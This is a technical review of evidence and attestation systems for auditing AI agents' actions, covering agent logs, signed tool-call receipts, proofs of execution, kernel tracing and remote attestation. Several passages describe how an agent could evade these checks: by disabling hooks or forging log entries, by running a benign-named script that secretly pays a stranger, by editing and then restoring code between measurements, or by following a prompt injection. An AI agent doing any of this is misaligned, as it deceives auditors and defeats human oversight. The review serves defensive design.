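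This separation protects a log entry only after it has left the harness. Their introduction places capture inside the "blast radius", the area the agent can influence, but their discussion places logging strictly outside it. Hooks and transcripts are inside, so an agent that can change its harness could switch off a hook or write a false entry before the collector receives it. The registry needs protection too. According to Kainan and Hershman, the agents in the OpenAI incident exchanged messages through an internal server running Artifactory, JFrog's own registry product.

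The company holds the key, as with logs that an operator keeps alone, so it could sign a new statement that leaves out a session. The gate would still pass the commit because it has no independent list of sessions. Kainan and Hershman concede that a signature doesn't show that the collector reported every session.

They describe the components but don't report running them. Their sample records are illustrations, and one accidentally shows why a gate should also check contents. In the sample session, the agent reports adding a rate limiter to a file, but the hash recorded for that file, which begins with e3b0c442, is the SHA-256 hash of empty data. The hash is presumably a placeholder, but in a real log it would mean that the agent had written an empty file while the accompanying statement gave the result as "COMPLETED".

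### A receipt for each call

The collector in Agentic Process Evidence signs once, at the end. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, has a separate component sign every tool call. A wrapper between the agent and its tools hashes the input, forwards the call and hashes the result. A local service then signs the receipt

Rᵢ = ⟨id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, tᵢ, σ⟩

where tᵢ is the time and σ is the signature. Other small models and rule-based checkers read these receipts, look for departures from a written list of permitted actions, and can have the agent paused.

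For the invoice, the receipt would contain hashes of the payment order and of the bank's reply as the wrapper received it. If the agent wrote "paid" after a rejection, the auditor could compare the saved reply with the receipt. This is better evidence than the agent's own summary, but the signing service runs on the operator's machine, so the operator could have it sign an invented reply. A receipt signed by the bank would not have this weakness.

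Gupta ran 150 test episodes, but several of the reported results disagree:

| | Text | Results table |
|---|---|---|
| Faster detection than ordinary log monitoring | 12.4% | 45% (11.9 seconds instead of 21.8) |
| Time to stop the agent after detection | About 6 seconds | 9.2 seconds |
| False alarms | Under 7% | 9% |

The results therefore support little more than the claim that the system detected violations within seconds. They also conflict with the paper's claim that an agent can't perform an undetected operation. Gupta reports that the receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions in 85% of the 150 episodes. In the other 22 or so, the receipts didn't establish exactly what the agent had done.

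### Proof of Execution

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) goes further and divides the agent's work among components with different powers. The planner, which contains the language model, can only propose an action. A Gateway checks the proposal against a contract and signs its decision. Only the Effector has the credentials to carry out the action, and a Recorder signs the history.

The result is a single object (C, T, R), where C is the contract, T the signed history and R the data needed for replay, such as tool replies and random seeds. A validator accepts it if the object is well formed and passes five checks:

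- The whole run begins with a valid permission under the contract.
- Each action has its own permission from the Gateway.
- No effect follows a refusal.
- The hash chain and the signatures are intact.
- The replay data match the hashes in the history.

The Effector may not pay the invoice until the Recorder has confirmed that it has sealed an entry for the payment. If nothing else can pay, every payment must have an entry. Rhodes and Kang present this as a proof of completeness, but it depends on how the company handles its bank credentials. Their bound on the chance that the validator accepts a misleading record is

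negl(λ) + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The first term covers broken signatures and hashes and is tiny. The other three are the probabilities that an effect is missing from the history, that the replay data omit an input, and that the Recorder's clock goes backwards. If employees keep a copy of the bank password, ε_tc could be large, and stronger cryptography wouldn't reduce it. The paper gives no measured values for these three probabilities.

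The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a run, which is negligible for a payment. A history of eight events compressed to 1.1 kilobytes, excluding the stored tool replies, which can take 10 to 100 times as much space. Rhodes and Kang also injected altered histories and actions that bypassed the Gateway, with 10,000 trials of each, and the validator rejected all of them. They note that the rejections follow from the design. The validator rejected bypassing actions because the history contained them without a valid permission. A payment made with a leaked password would not appear in the history, so the validator could not reject it.

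The four designs differ in how much of them anyone has tried:

| Design | Built and measured | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Haeberlen and colleagues | Recording and replay of a commercial game; four cheats run; spot checks on a database | Several processor cores, signed input devices, use in the cloud |
| Kainan and Hershman | No operating results; record formats and sample records | Collector, registry and gate working together |
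| Gupta | Receipts and checkers in 150 episodes, with inconsistent figures | Sharing evidence between organisations, proofs that hide the data |
| Rhodes and Kang | Prototype on one machine; delay, storage and two kinds of injected attack | Several Gateways, realistic attacks, replay after 30 days |

### Calls that never reach the collector

Kainan and Hershman note that a collector can record only the calls that reach it, and that the absence of a session must not count as a pass. If an employee starts a second agent without the collector, no log exists for that agent. If the first agent runs a program that contacts the bank directly, a proxy for tool calls doesn't record that connection.

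Recorders also differ in what happens when they fail. Rhodes and Kang's design blocks an action until the Recorder has confirmed its entry, so a broken Recorder stops the invoice payments. By default, the recorder that Seyedkazemi Ardebili describes logs its own errors and lets the agent continue. This keeps the business running but can leave a gap in the record just when something unusual happens. An attacker who can cause such an error can create the gap on purpose.

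Moving the recorder to a better-protected place makes the log harder to alter, but the recorder still doesn't capture everything. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) put it in a separate hardware-protected virtual machine. They state that even this doesn't provide a complete trace of the agent's computations or establish the intent behind permitted actions.

### A payment script called archive_invoices.sh

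Suppose the collector does see every call, and the agent runs the command `./archive_invoices.sh`. The script moves the invoice PDF to another folder, as its name suggests. It then orders the bank to transfer 4,200 euros to a stranger's account, prints "1 invoice archived" and ends normally.

| Recorder | What it contains afterwards |
|---|---|
| Hook or transcript | The command and the text "1 invoice archived" |
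| Signed receipt for the call | Hashes of the command and of that text |
| Proxy for model and tool calls | The model's request to run the script |
| Tracing in the operating system's kernel | The script's process, the files it opened and its connection to the bank |
| AVM log | Enough to repeat everything the script did |

The first three recorders have recorded the call correctly, but none of them has recorded the payment, so an auditor who searches their logs for payments will find nothing suspicious. A faithful record of a command shows only what the agent asked the shell to do, and the effect depends on the script.

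The collector could also save a copy of the script, which would reveal this payment if somebody read the code. But the script could take the account number from another file or download a second program while it runs, so the collector would have to save those too.

Even an AVM audit would report no fault if the script was part of the agreed image, because the auditor's copy would make the same payment. The auditor could still find the order by examining the replay, where the copy's memory would contain the bank account number in plain text.

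Kernel tracing records events closer to an action's effect and needs no replay. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a mechanism that runs small, verified programs inside the operating system's kernel. It observes system calls and captures encrypted traffic at points where the software handles it in unencrypted form. On the company's laptop, it could show that a process connected to the bank at 14:00 and possibly what the process sent. However, the company controls the kernel and could turn the tracing off.

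The auditor also has to connect the payment with the agent's command. *ExecWeave* (2026) explains that this is difficult because the agent's log contains the tool call, but the call's lower-level effects appear only in the operating system's log, which doesn't show the call that caused them. Matching calls to effects by time is unreliable. If two agents each start a script at 14:00:03 and one connection to the bank opens at 14:00:04, either script could have opened it. Recording what started each process helps, but a script can pass the order to a background program that was already running.

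The company can avoid much of this problem by keeping the bank password away from any agent that has a shell. A separate payment tool could hold the password and accept only an amount, an account number and an invoice number. The recorded call would then contain the details the auditor needs, and `archive_invoices.sh` could still move the PDF but could not log in to the bank.

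## Proving that an operation ran on a small device: C-FLAT, APEX and OAT

A payment tool that accepts only an amount, an account number and an invoice number can be a short, fixed program. Years before AI agents made payments, researchers studied how to prove that such programs ran correctly on embedded devices, the small computers inside pumps, sensors and robot arms. For example, a hospital that orders a syringe pump to inject a dose wants evidence of the injection, which a hash of the pump's program file can't provide. C-FLAT attests the path that execution takes through a program. APEX proves that a function ran from start to end and produced a particular output. OAT attests one operation, including the data it depends on.

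C-FLAT, APEX and OAT all address attacks that leave the program file unchanged. Suppose a pump's program reserves 128 bytes for a sensor reading but copies 200 bytes into that space. The extra bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, which may contain the dose or the address where the program should continue. In return-oriented programming, an attacker uses such errors to run short pieces of the existing program in a new order. The attacker adds no code, so a measurement of the program still matches its reference value.

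### C-FLAT: hashing the path

Abera, Asokan and colleagues (2016), in *C-FLAT*, divide a program into blocks, each of which ends where execution can branch. A simplified pump program might have five:

| Block | What it does | Next block |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reads the dose and compares it with the limit | B if within the limit, otherwise E |
| B | Checks whether any steps remain | C if yes, otherwise D |
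| C | Moves the plunger by one step | B |
| D | Reports "done" | End |
| E | Reports "refused" | End |

A protected measurement engine sets a hash to zero and updates it at every block. If the pump refuses a dose, the engine computes a = H(0 || A) and then e = H(a || E). The verifier interprets e as a refusal.

The loop between B and C causes a problem. A dose of three steps takes the path A, B, C, B, C, B, C, B, D, and every other dose would give a different final hash. If the loop also contained a branch, 20 rounds would have 2²⁰ possible paths, or more than a million. C-FLAT therefore measures the loop separately:

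1. The engine computes a = H(0 || A) and stores it when execution reaches the loop.
2. For each round, it computes p = H(H(0 || B) || C) from a fresh start and counts how often p occurs.
3. When the loop ends, it continues from the stored value with b = H(a || B) and d = H(b || D).
4. It signs d, the pair (p, 3) and the verifier's nonce, along with the value a to show where the loop began.

The verifier now needs only three hashes (d, e and p) for this program, and it compares the count with the dose. If an attacker makes execution jump from A straight to C, the engine produces a hash that matches none of the three. If the attacker changes the dose from 3 to 30, the hashes stay the same but the count rises to 30.

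Abera and colleagues tested C-FLAT on a Raspberry Pi 2 with an open-source syringe pump program of 13,000 instructions. The engine ran in the "secure world" of Arm's TrustZone, a processor feature that separates trusted code from ordinary software. A tool rewrote the program's branch instructions to notify the engine before each branch. This added 1.2 seconds to an injection of 0.5 ml and 4.8 seconds to one of 2 ml. The paper gives the overhead as 0.03% to 0.13%, but that assumes an hour-long injection. For a ten-second injection of 0.5 ml, the same delay would be an overhead of 12%. The reports were at most 1,527 bytes long.

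The researchers also wrote three exploits for the pump, and C-FLAT's reports contained evidence of each:

- A chain of existing code moved the plunger without a command, which produced an unknown hash.
- A changed dose variable altered the number of loop rounds.
- A changed table of keypad signals made the program register a key that nobody had pressed. The round count of the loop that searches this table revealed the key.

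C-FLAT shows what the program did, but not what it should have done. To recognise the second and third attacks, the verifier has to learn from another source which dose someone ordered and whether anyone pressed a key.

The verifier also needs a complete list of valid hashes. The prototype's list came from running the program on a set of inputs, so a legitimate but rare path could look like an attack. Abera and colleagues exclude from their scope attacks that change data without affecting the path. For example, an attacker could change a pointer so that the program sends out a secret key instead of a sensor reading, and every hash would still match.

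### APEX: a flag that software cannot write

The smallest controllers have no TrustZone. *A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) describes APEX, originally called VAPE, a system for chips that run at 1 to 16 MHz and can address about 64 kilobytes of memory. The cheapest TPM costs about ten times as much as the MSP430, one of these chips. The researchers assume that an attacker may control all the ordinary software on the chip.

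A proof of execution works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a random challenge and specifies two memory ranges, one for the function's code and one for its output.
2. Ordinary software on the chip stores these settings and starts the function.
3. A small added circuit watches the processor and controls a one-bit flag called EXEC, which no software can write.
4. After the function ends, trusted code in read-only memory computes HMAC(k, code, output, settings). HMAC is a hash that requires a secret key. The key k comes from the chip's master key and the challenge, and the settings include the flag.
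5. The verifier computes the same value for the expected code, the reported output and EXEC = 1. If the two values match, it accepts the proof.

The circuit sets the flag to 1 only when the processor reaches the function's first instruction. Several events set it back to 0:

| Event that clears the flag | What an attacker could otherwise do |
|---|---|
| Execution enters the function after its first instruction | Skip the check of the dose limit |
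| Execution leaves early, or an interrupt occurs | Pause the function and alter its intermediate results |
| A peripheral uses direct memory access during the run | Alter the results without using the processor |
| Anything changes the code before the proof is ready | Run other code, then put the approved code back |
| Other software writes to the output range | Replace the result |
| The challenge or the memory ranges change | Answer a new challenge with an old run |
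| The chip restarts | Present an unfinished run as complete |

After an event clears the flag, the function has to start again from the beginning. An earlier design, SMART, checked the code before starting it, so it could show only that execution had begun.

A chip with APEX needs about 2% more registers and 12% more logic units than the same chip with ordinary remote attestation. APEX doesn't slow down the function, and computing a proof over 8 kilobytes takes about 0.9 seconds at 8 MHz. But the circuit has to be part of the chip, so a hospital can't add APEX to its existing pumps with a software update. The prototype ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a designer can reconfigure.

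De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues support their security claim with a formal proof instead of sample attacks. In their definition, an attacker wins if the verifier accepts a proof although the function did not run completely between the challenge and the reply, or accepts an output that this run did not produce. They prove that

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ negl(l)

where l is the security parameter, which is also the length of the challenge in bits. This covers every attack within their model, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. The model assumes that the processor follows its specification and that nobody tampers with the chip physically.

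The proof doesn't guarantee that the function is free of bugs. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) points out that APEX alone doesn't protect against control-flow attacks, so malformed input could still make the approved function take a wrong path. *Tiny-CFA* includes a record of the function's path in the protected output, and needs no hardware beyond what proofs of execution already require.

The verifier needs the chip's secret key to check an APEX proof, and anyone with that key can also forge one. A hospital that checks its own pumps has no reason to deceive itself, but an outside auditor who suspects the hospital would need a separate key or a signature. APEX also proves only that the dose function ran. Other software on the same chip could move the plunger before or after that run without invalidating the proof.

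### OAT: the path and the data

Robot controllers have a problem similar to the invoice auditor's, because a compromised arm can ignore a command and still report success. *OAT* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2018; published at a security conference in 2020) lets a programmer mark where an operation, such as one movement of the arm, begins and ends. The device then sends a signed report on that operation along with its result.

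Sun and colleagues define "operation execution integrity" by two conditions. First, execution must follow a path that the program permits, and every function must return to the place that called it. Second, no critical variable may change between a permitted write and the next permitted read:

value before the read = value after the last write

For the first condition, OAT records one bit for each conditional branch. In the five-block program, a dose of three steps gives the bits 11110, because the dose is within the limit, steps remain three times, and then none remain. A refused dose gives a single 0. The verifier uses the bits to follow the run's path through the program's structure, so it doesn't need C-FLAT's list of valid hashes. OAT also records the destination of each jump whose target the program computes while running. It combines all function returns into one hash, because they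 are frequent and listing each one would make the record too long. On average, these traces are 2.24% as long as traces that include every return.

For the second condition, the program sends a copy of each critical variable to the secure world each time it writes one. At each read, the measurement engine compares the current value with the copy. If a buffer error changes the dose from 3 to 30, the engine finds the difference at the next read. The verifier can detect this without knowing which dose was ordered. OAT's compiler selects the variables that determine branches, but programmers have to mark others that matter, such as the arm's target position.

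Sun and colleagues tested five open-source programs on a HiKey development board with TrustZone:

| Program | Time without OAT | Time with OAT | Size of report | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syringe pump | 10.19 s | 10.38 s | 69 bytes | 5.6 s |
| House alarm | 5.28 s | 5.36 s | 44 bytes | 0.61 s |
| Movement controller | 10.01 s | 10.13 s | 913 bytes | 1.74 s |
| Rover controller | 2.55 s | 2.66 s | 10 bytes | 0.13 s |
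| Light controller | 5.33 s | 5.56 s | 205 bytes | 1.35 s |

The average overhead is 2.7%, but all five operations take several seconds. Starting and ending an attestation takes about 64 milliseconds however long the operation runs, so a 50-millisecond operation would take more than twice as long with attestation. By the figures in the table, verification is about 3.5 times as fast as the operation on average, though the paper describes it as an order of magnitude faster.

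OAT detected all three kinds of attack that the researchers tried: an overwritten function pointer, a corrupted critical variable and an operation that nobody had requested. They had to add the vulnerabilities to the programs, and they describe the tests as simple. The prototype supports only single-threaded programs.

### The gap between checking and use

OAT assumes that attackers can't change the program's code or the added reporting instructions. C-FLAT relies on a separate measurement of the code and on hardware that stops attackers from running code they have written into data memory. If an attacker can get around these protections, an occasional measurement of the code isn't enough:

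| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The verifier measures the pump's code, which matches the reference value |
| 12:10 | An attacker installs an altered dose function |
| 12:20 | The pump runs the altered function |
| 12:50 | The attacker restores the original code |
| 13:00 | The verifier measures the code again, and it still matches |

Security researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Measuring more often makes the attack harder but takes processor time, and an attacker who knows the schedule can still strike between two measurements.

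APEX closes the gap for a single run, because any change to the function's code between the start of the run and the finished proof clears the flag. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) closes it for the whole period between measurements, with two designs in which hardware detects writes to the measured memory. RATA-A, for devices with a reliable clock, stores the time of the last change where software can't alter it and includes this time in the evidence. At 13:00, the verifier would find the correct code but also learn that something had changed it at 12:50. RATA-B, for devices without such a clock, uses the verifier's challenges to date the last change.

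The invoice agent's laptop has the same gap. An agent with access to a shell could edit the payment script, run it and restore the original. The measurement from start-up and a hash of the script taken that evening would both match the expected values. Linux can be set to hash files as they load, which would record the altered script unless the agent can switch that option off.

### Why a language model has no reference path

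All three systems require someone to know in advance what a correct run looks like. For a pump, the program's structure defines a correct run, and that structure has a limited number of branches. An agent with ten tools that takes 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of tool calls, before counting the different inputs. OAT could record which sequence occurred without a list of them all, but no program structure determines which sequence is right for a particular invoice.

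Attesting the path inside the model's own software wouldn't help either, because that software performs much the same calculations for each token, whatever the text. The paths for "pay the supplier" and "pay the stranger" are nearly identical, and the difference is in the numbers. C-FLAT does not cover changes to the numbers that leave the path unchanged.

OAT does check data, but a prompt injection wouldn't violate its second condition. Suppose hidden text in the invoice causes the model to choose a stranger's account number. The agent writes this number to a variable in the normal way, and the payment tool later reads the same number, so OAT would report that the operation ran correctly.

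The payment tool is much closer to a pump controller. It might check the amount against the limit of 5,000 euros, build a payment order and send it to the bank. A proof of execution could show that this exact code ran from start to end, accepted 4,200 euros and produced an order for a particular account. The auditor would know that the tool had applied the limit, which the agent's log can't establish. But the proof wouldn't show why the agent made the payment, because the call to the tool came from the model.

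APEX would also need changes for this job. A laptop handles interrupts constantly, and blocking them while it waits for the bank's reply would freeze it. A designer could instead prove that two short functions ran, one that builds the order and one that processes the reply, and link them with a transaction number. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues compare APEX's authenticated outputs with those of SGX, so on a larger machine a TEE could provide similar evidence for the payment tool.

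### AEGIS: rules in place of a path

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, propose a way to check agents on supercomputers without a reference path. Their system, AEGIS, attests whether an agent's observed actions satisfy rules derived from its authorised job. They are concerned with agents that have valid credentials but follow an attacker's instructions, for example after a prompt injection in a shared file of genetic data. AEGIS works in five steps:

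1. The system creates a set of rules for the job. They list the files that the agent may access, the servers it may contact and the tools it may run, and set limits on data, time and memory. A person can write the rules or use a template, or a language model can infer them from the job's description.
2. AEGIS signs the rules and ties them to the job's number in Slurm, the software that schedules work on the machine.
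3. On each computer in the cluster, a collector uses eBPF, the same mechanism as *AgentSight*, to observe six system calls. They cover opening, reading and writing files, connecting to servers, sending data and starting programs.
4. Every second, the collector signs a record of the agent's actions and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the rules.
5. If the agent has broken a rule, AEGIS can slow the job down, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

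The verifier also compares agents with one another. If one agent writes a file and another reads it soon afterwards, AEGIS raises an alert, because the two may be cooperating to move data out even though neither would look suspicious alone.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks: hidden instructions in shared research files, the same in a temporary folder that several users share, a compromised tool, and two cooperating agents. They ran them on one AMD server and in a separate simulation with the same rules:

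| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Four attacks on the server, three trials each | All detected, after a median of 0.5 seconds |
| Simulation with every check | Four of four detected |
| Simulation without known attack patterns | Three of four detected |
| Simulation with file-path rules only | None detected |
| Three conventional security tools | Two of four detected by each |
| A tool that analyses each agent separately | None detected |
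| 42 harmless actions in six workflows | No false alarms |

The delay was 0.5 seconds because the researchers started each attack halfway through a one-second interval. With ten-second intervals, the delay was five seconds. In the median case, at most 519 bytes left the machine before detection, but the attacks sent only small amounts of data. On a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an agent could send about 600 megabytes in half a second. AEGIS can stop an attack only after the first violation.

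The absence of false alarms in 42 actions is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the actions are independent, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7% per action, at the 95% confidence level. The attack patterns are also off by default. Without them, the simulated version of AEGIS missed the compromised tool, although the rules on sensitive files and outgoing data caught an attack of this kind on the server.

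The verifier used less than 0.055% of the processor's time at the one-second setting. Observing the system calls adds more overhead. In tests that only opened or read files, opening took 24% longer and reading took 28% longer. From the simulation, the researchers estimate an overhead of 0.3% to 3.9% for whole jobs with ten agents, depending on how much the job uses files.

"Attestation" has a weaker meaning here than for a TPM. Li and colleagues assume that the kernel, the collector and the scheduler are trustworthy, and the computing centre controls all three. AEGIS can therefore protect the centre from a hijacked agent, but an outsider who suspects the centre would still have to trust it to provide honest evidence. An action also counts as a violation only if the rules cover it, so Li and colleagues recommend that people review the rules where security matters most.

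AEGIS would catch the script `archive_invoices.sh` if its rules let the agent run only the payment tool, because starting any other program, whatever its name, would break them. But if a prompt injection leads the agent to pay a stranger through the permitted tool and bank, none of the six system calls looks wrong. They show a connection and a number of bytes, but not the account number, which is inside the encrypted traffic. The company could add a list of approved accounts to the payment tool, and a proof of execution could then show the auditor that the tool had checked the list.

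## Checking evidence from unlike devices: Private Cloud Compute, TrustMee and TRACE

A proof that the payment tool checked its list of accounts helps an auditor only if the auditor can read it. The evidence for a single payment may come from several kinds of device. The manager might approve the invoice on an Android phone while the agent runs on a laptop with a TPM and the model runs on a rented server. Each device signs evidence in a different format with a key from a different manufacturer, and the auditor's phone has no software to read most of these formats.

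### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it measures | Where the nonce goes | Whose key signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android key attestation | A new key and its rules of use, the phone's boot state and patch levels, and the app that requested the key | A challenge field in the key's certificate | A key in the phone's TEE or security chip, with certificates leading to Google |
| TPM quote | The selected registers, combined into one hash | The field for outside data | An attestation key in the TPM, linked to the manufacturer's certificate |
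| AMD SEV-SNP report | The initial memory of a confidential virtual machine | A 64-byte field for outside data | A key specific to the chip and its firmware version, or one that AMD issues to a cloud provider |
| Intel TDX quote | The virtual machine's initial memory, and four registers that its software can extend | A 64-byte field for outside data | A key in an Intel enclave on the same machine, certified by Intel |
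| Arm CCA token | The platform's firmware, the virtual machine's initial memory, and four registers that its software can extend | A 64-byte challenge field | One key for the platform and another for the virtual machine; the platform's part contains a hash of the second key |

An Android phone produces its attestation when it creates a key, so the nonce shows when the key was created, not when the manager later used it to sign an approval. The attestation still helps establish authority, because it shows whether the phone requires a fingerprint or PIN before using the key.

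AMD's report covers only what was in memory at launch. If the virtual machine loads the agent program afterwards, other software has to measure it. The extendable registers in Intel's and Arm's designs work like a TPM's, so an operator could add the hash of each action record to one of them, as Sokolov recommends for TPMs. The 64-byte fields can also hold both a 32-byte nonce and a SHA-256 hash of the outcome.

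Cloud providers also wrap the same evidence in their own formats. Microsoft's Azure, for example, gives its confidential virtual machines a virtual TPM, which issues TPM quotes on top of the AMD or Intel evidence. *TrustMee* reports that the open-source verifier Trustee therefore treats AMD and Intel machines with and without this layer as four separate platforms. NVIDIA's graphics processors use another protocol. A small sensor may support none of these formats. It may instead use a scheme such as APEX, which proves only that one function ran and relies on a key the sensor shares with the verifier.

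### Which route suits a weak or offline terminal

The passport model in RFC 9334 needs a connection to the verifier when the laptop fetches its verdict, while the background-check model needs one when the relying party examines the laptop.

An auditor's phone without a connection can use only the passport model, and it needs a reasonably accurate clock to reject expired verdicts. A phone with a connection can easily forward the data needed for a background check. In *TrustMee*'s tests, a complete request, including the manufacturers' certificates, was about 6 kilobytes for AMD evidence and 29 kilobytes for Intel TDX evidence.

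The background check is usually the better choice for a weak device that produces evidence, such as a sensor. The sensor sends its evidence once, to a relying party it is already communicating with, and doesn't have to contact a verifier or store and renew the verdict.

Somebody could copy a passport from an approved laptop to another machine. To stop the other machine from using it, the verdict can include a public key whose private half stays in the approved laptop. The phone sends a nonce, the laptop signs it with the private key, and the phone checks the signature without an internet connection. A valid signature shows that the phone is dealing with the approved laptop, but not that the laptop's software is unchanged since the verdict. The offline phone also can't check whether a manufacturer has since revoked a certificate. A short expiry time limits both risks, but the laptop can't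 renew its verdict if it is offline too.

RFC 9334 ends once the relying party has judged the result. An individual IETF draft describes one possible next step, in which the relying party releases a secret key to an attested machine and keeps an auditable record of that decision. A bank could similarly store the verdict it relied on with the payment order, so that the auditor can examine both a week later.

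### Common formats and what one verdict loses

Three IETF specifications define common formats, so that each relying party doesn't have to interpret every device's evidence:

- An Entity Attestation Token (EAT), defined in RFC 9711, is a set of claims about a device, such as its hardware model, its measurements and the nonce.
- AR4SI, short for Attestation Results for Secure Interactions, defines scores in eight categories: the device's identity, configuration, loaded programs, file system and hardware, the protection of its memory and storage from outsiders, and the sources of its data.
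- An EAT Attestation Result (EAR) is a token in which a verifier reports these scores with an overall status. Veraison's results in Sokolov's experiment had this form.

Arm's CCA token is a form of EAT, the common token, but AMD and Intel servers still produce their own binary structures. A verifier has to interpret these before it can issue a common verdict.

Suppose a bank receives the overall status "affirming" for two machines that run invoice agents. One is a laptop whose start-up measurements match the reference values. The other is a server that runs the agent in a confidential virtual machine. Only the server protects the agent from changes an administrator makes after the measurement, and the overall status doesn't show this difference. The score for memory protection can show it, if the verifier fills it in and the bank's software reads it.

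Some information has no category. For example, Kata Containers, which runs packaged programs in small virtual machines, uses a policy that lists the programs and commands the host may start. Trustee passes only a hash of this policy to the rules that produce the verdict. The hash is enough to identify a previously approved policy, but not to determine whether an unfamiliar one allows an extra payment program. An auditor who may need such details should therefore ask for the original evidence and the policy as well as the verdict.

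### Private Cloud Compute

Apple avoids much of this conversion by building both the device that checks and the server that it checks. Its Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone on servers with Apple chips. The iPhone is both verifier and relying party, and it completes its check before it sends any personal data:

1. Apple enters the measurement of each production software release in a public append-only log and publishes the software images for researchers.
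2. Each server's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, signs a statement with the software's measurement and a public key that belongs to the server.
3. The iPhone receives statements from several servers, follows their certificates to Apple, and confirms that the log contains the measurements.
4. It encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it.
5. One of these servers decrypts the request, computes the answer, and deletes the user's data.

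The public log makes it harder for Apple to target one user secretly. Without the log, Apple could give that person's iPhone an extra reference value and send their requests to a server running spying software. To do this now, Apple would have to put the spying release in the log, where researchers can find it, or change the iPhone's checks. The user still relies on Apple for the chips, their certificates and the phone. Researchers can check Apple's description of the server software by running the published version in a virtual environment on a Mac.

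This is good evidence of which code can read a request, and ordinary phones get it without any effort from their owners. But it gives almost no evidence of actions. If the server reads an invoice and answers "4,200 euros", the iPhone can check which release produced the answer, but not whether the amount is correct or what another app then does with it. To protect privacy, Apple built the servers to keep nothing about a request after answering it, so an auditor would find no record there later. An agent on such a server would need to give the user a signed record before the server deleted its data.

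Like Apple's Private Cloud Compute, WhatsApp's Private Processing and Google's Private AI Compute have the user's device check an attested server before sending a request. *TrustMee* also mentions Google's Project Oak, which puts a signed endorsement of each program's measurement in a public log and provides a library that clients can use to check it. That library works only with Oak's software, and Apple's check works only with Apple's servers.

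### TrustMee: checking code that comes with the evidence

A verifier that checks devices from many manufacturers needs separate code for each type of device. Trustee has 11 modules for this, which run as ordinary programs with full access to the verifier's machine. They read complicated data that an attacker may have written, using large libraries with a history of serious flaws. A flaw in the module for a rare sensor could let an attacker take over the verifier and forge verdicts about every other device.

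*TrustMee*, by researchers at Aalto University, Ericsson and Ghent University, describes a verifier with no device-specific code of its own. The device supplies the checking program, or an identifier with which the verifier can download it. For the invoice agent's server, a check would work as follows:

1. The server sends its evidence, the identifier of the checking program and, if it has them, the manufacturer's certificates.
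2. The verifier hashes the checking program and looks for a signature on it, for example from Intel.
3. The verifier runs the program in a WebAssembly sandbox, an isolated environment developed for running untrusted code in web browsers. It limits the program's computing time, and a program without a trusted signature gets no network access.
4. The program interprets the evidence, checks its signatures and returns a list of claims.
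5. The verifier adds the program's hash and its signer's public key to the claims, compares them all with its policy, and signs the verdict.

TrustMee lets the company being checked supply the program that checks its evidence, as Stone's AIVS format does, but TrustMee's verifier also measures that program by hashing it. If the company submits a program that approves everything, its hash differs from the approved one and the policy rejects the result. The verifier must also choose the policy before it reads the program's claims. Otherwise, a false program could label its evidence as Intel's and have the verifier judge it by Intel's rules.

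The policy can approve either one exact hash or any program from a trusted signer. Approving a signer saves work when Intel releases an update, but the company could then submit an old version with a known flaw. The signature therefore needs an expiry date, and the verifier needs a way to learn about revoked versions.

The sandbox protects the verifier from the checking program, but it doesn't make the program correct. The verifier gives the program the value that should appear in the evidence's field for outside data, and the program has to check that it does. A program that skipped this check would accept old evidence, much as Veraison's TPM scheme did.

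The researchers compared their verifier with Trustee on one Intel server, with 50 runs for each setting:

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Intel SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time compared with Trustee's own module | 3.67 times as long | 3.3% shorter | 6.7% shorter |
| Time compared with an ordinary program using the same library | 3.67 times as long | 3.17 times as long | 2.7 times as long |
| One-time compilation of the checking program | 514 ms | 272 ms | Similar to TDX |

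TrustMee's gain on Intel machines, shown in the first row, comes from replacing Intel's library with a faster one. If Trustee adopted the same library, it would finish in about a third of TrustMee's time. When the verifier did the cryptography for AMD evidence outside the sandbox, the extra time fell to less than 3 milliseconds, or 47% of Trustee's time. These two figures imply that Trustee's own check takes at most about 6 milliseconds and the slowest sandboxed version about 23. The difference matters little in practice because network delays, which the tests leave out, would probably be longer than either check.

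A checking program adds 3 to 4 megabytes to the first request if the device sends the program. Modern phones can run WebAssembly too, so an auditor's phone could in principle check evidence from an unfamiliar device. However, the measurements come from a server, and the phone would still need a trustworthy list of approved programs or signers. The paper leaves open who should maintain that list.

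The same interface also accepts evidence from software layers above the hardware. One of the researchers' checking programs reads the Kata policy and reports the permitted programs and commands, which Trustee's hash does not show. It first calls the AMD or Intel checking program to confirm that the policy belongs to that virtual machine. Another checking program adapts ReCFA, which records a program's path much as C-FLAT does. ReCFA's evidence is not backed by a hardware key, and the checking program reports this as a separate claim so that the verdict does not hide it.

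### TRACE: a common record for agents

A verdict on a machine doesn't cover an agent's tool calls. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is meant to combine the verdict and the tool calls in one signed record. OPAQUE, which sells confidential-computing software, contributed the specification, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would host it. TRACE builds on existing formats, including EAT for the record and SCITT for public registration.

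AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1*, the package page for the first draft, contains a sample record for a payment agent:

| Field | In the sample | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The name of a payment agent | Shows which agent the record concerns |
| Model | Provider, model name, version and a hash of the weights | Shows which model the operator declared |
| Runtime | AMD SEV-SNP and a measurement | Shows which software the virtual machine loaded |
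| Policy | A hash of the rules, their version and the mode "enforce" | Shows which rules applied, and whether they could block a call |
| Data class | "confidential" | Shows how the operator classified the data |
| Tool transcript | One hash and a count of three calls | Reveals changes to a separate list of calls |
| Build provenance | The build service and a hash | Links the software to its source |
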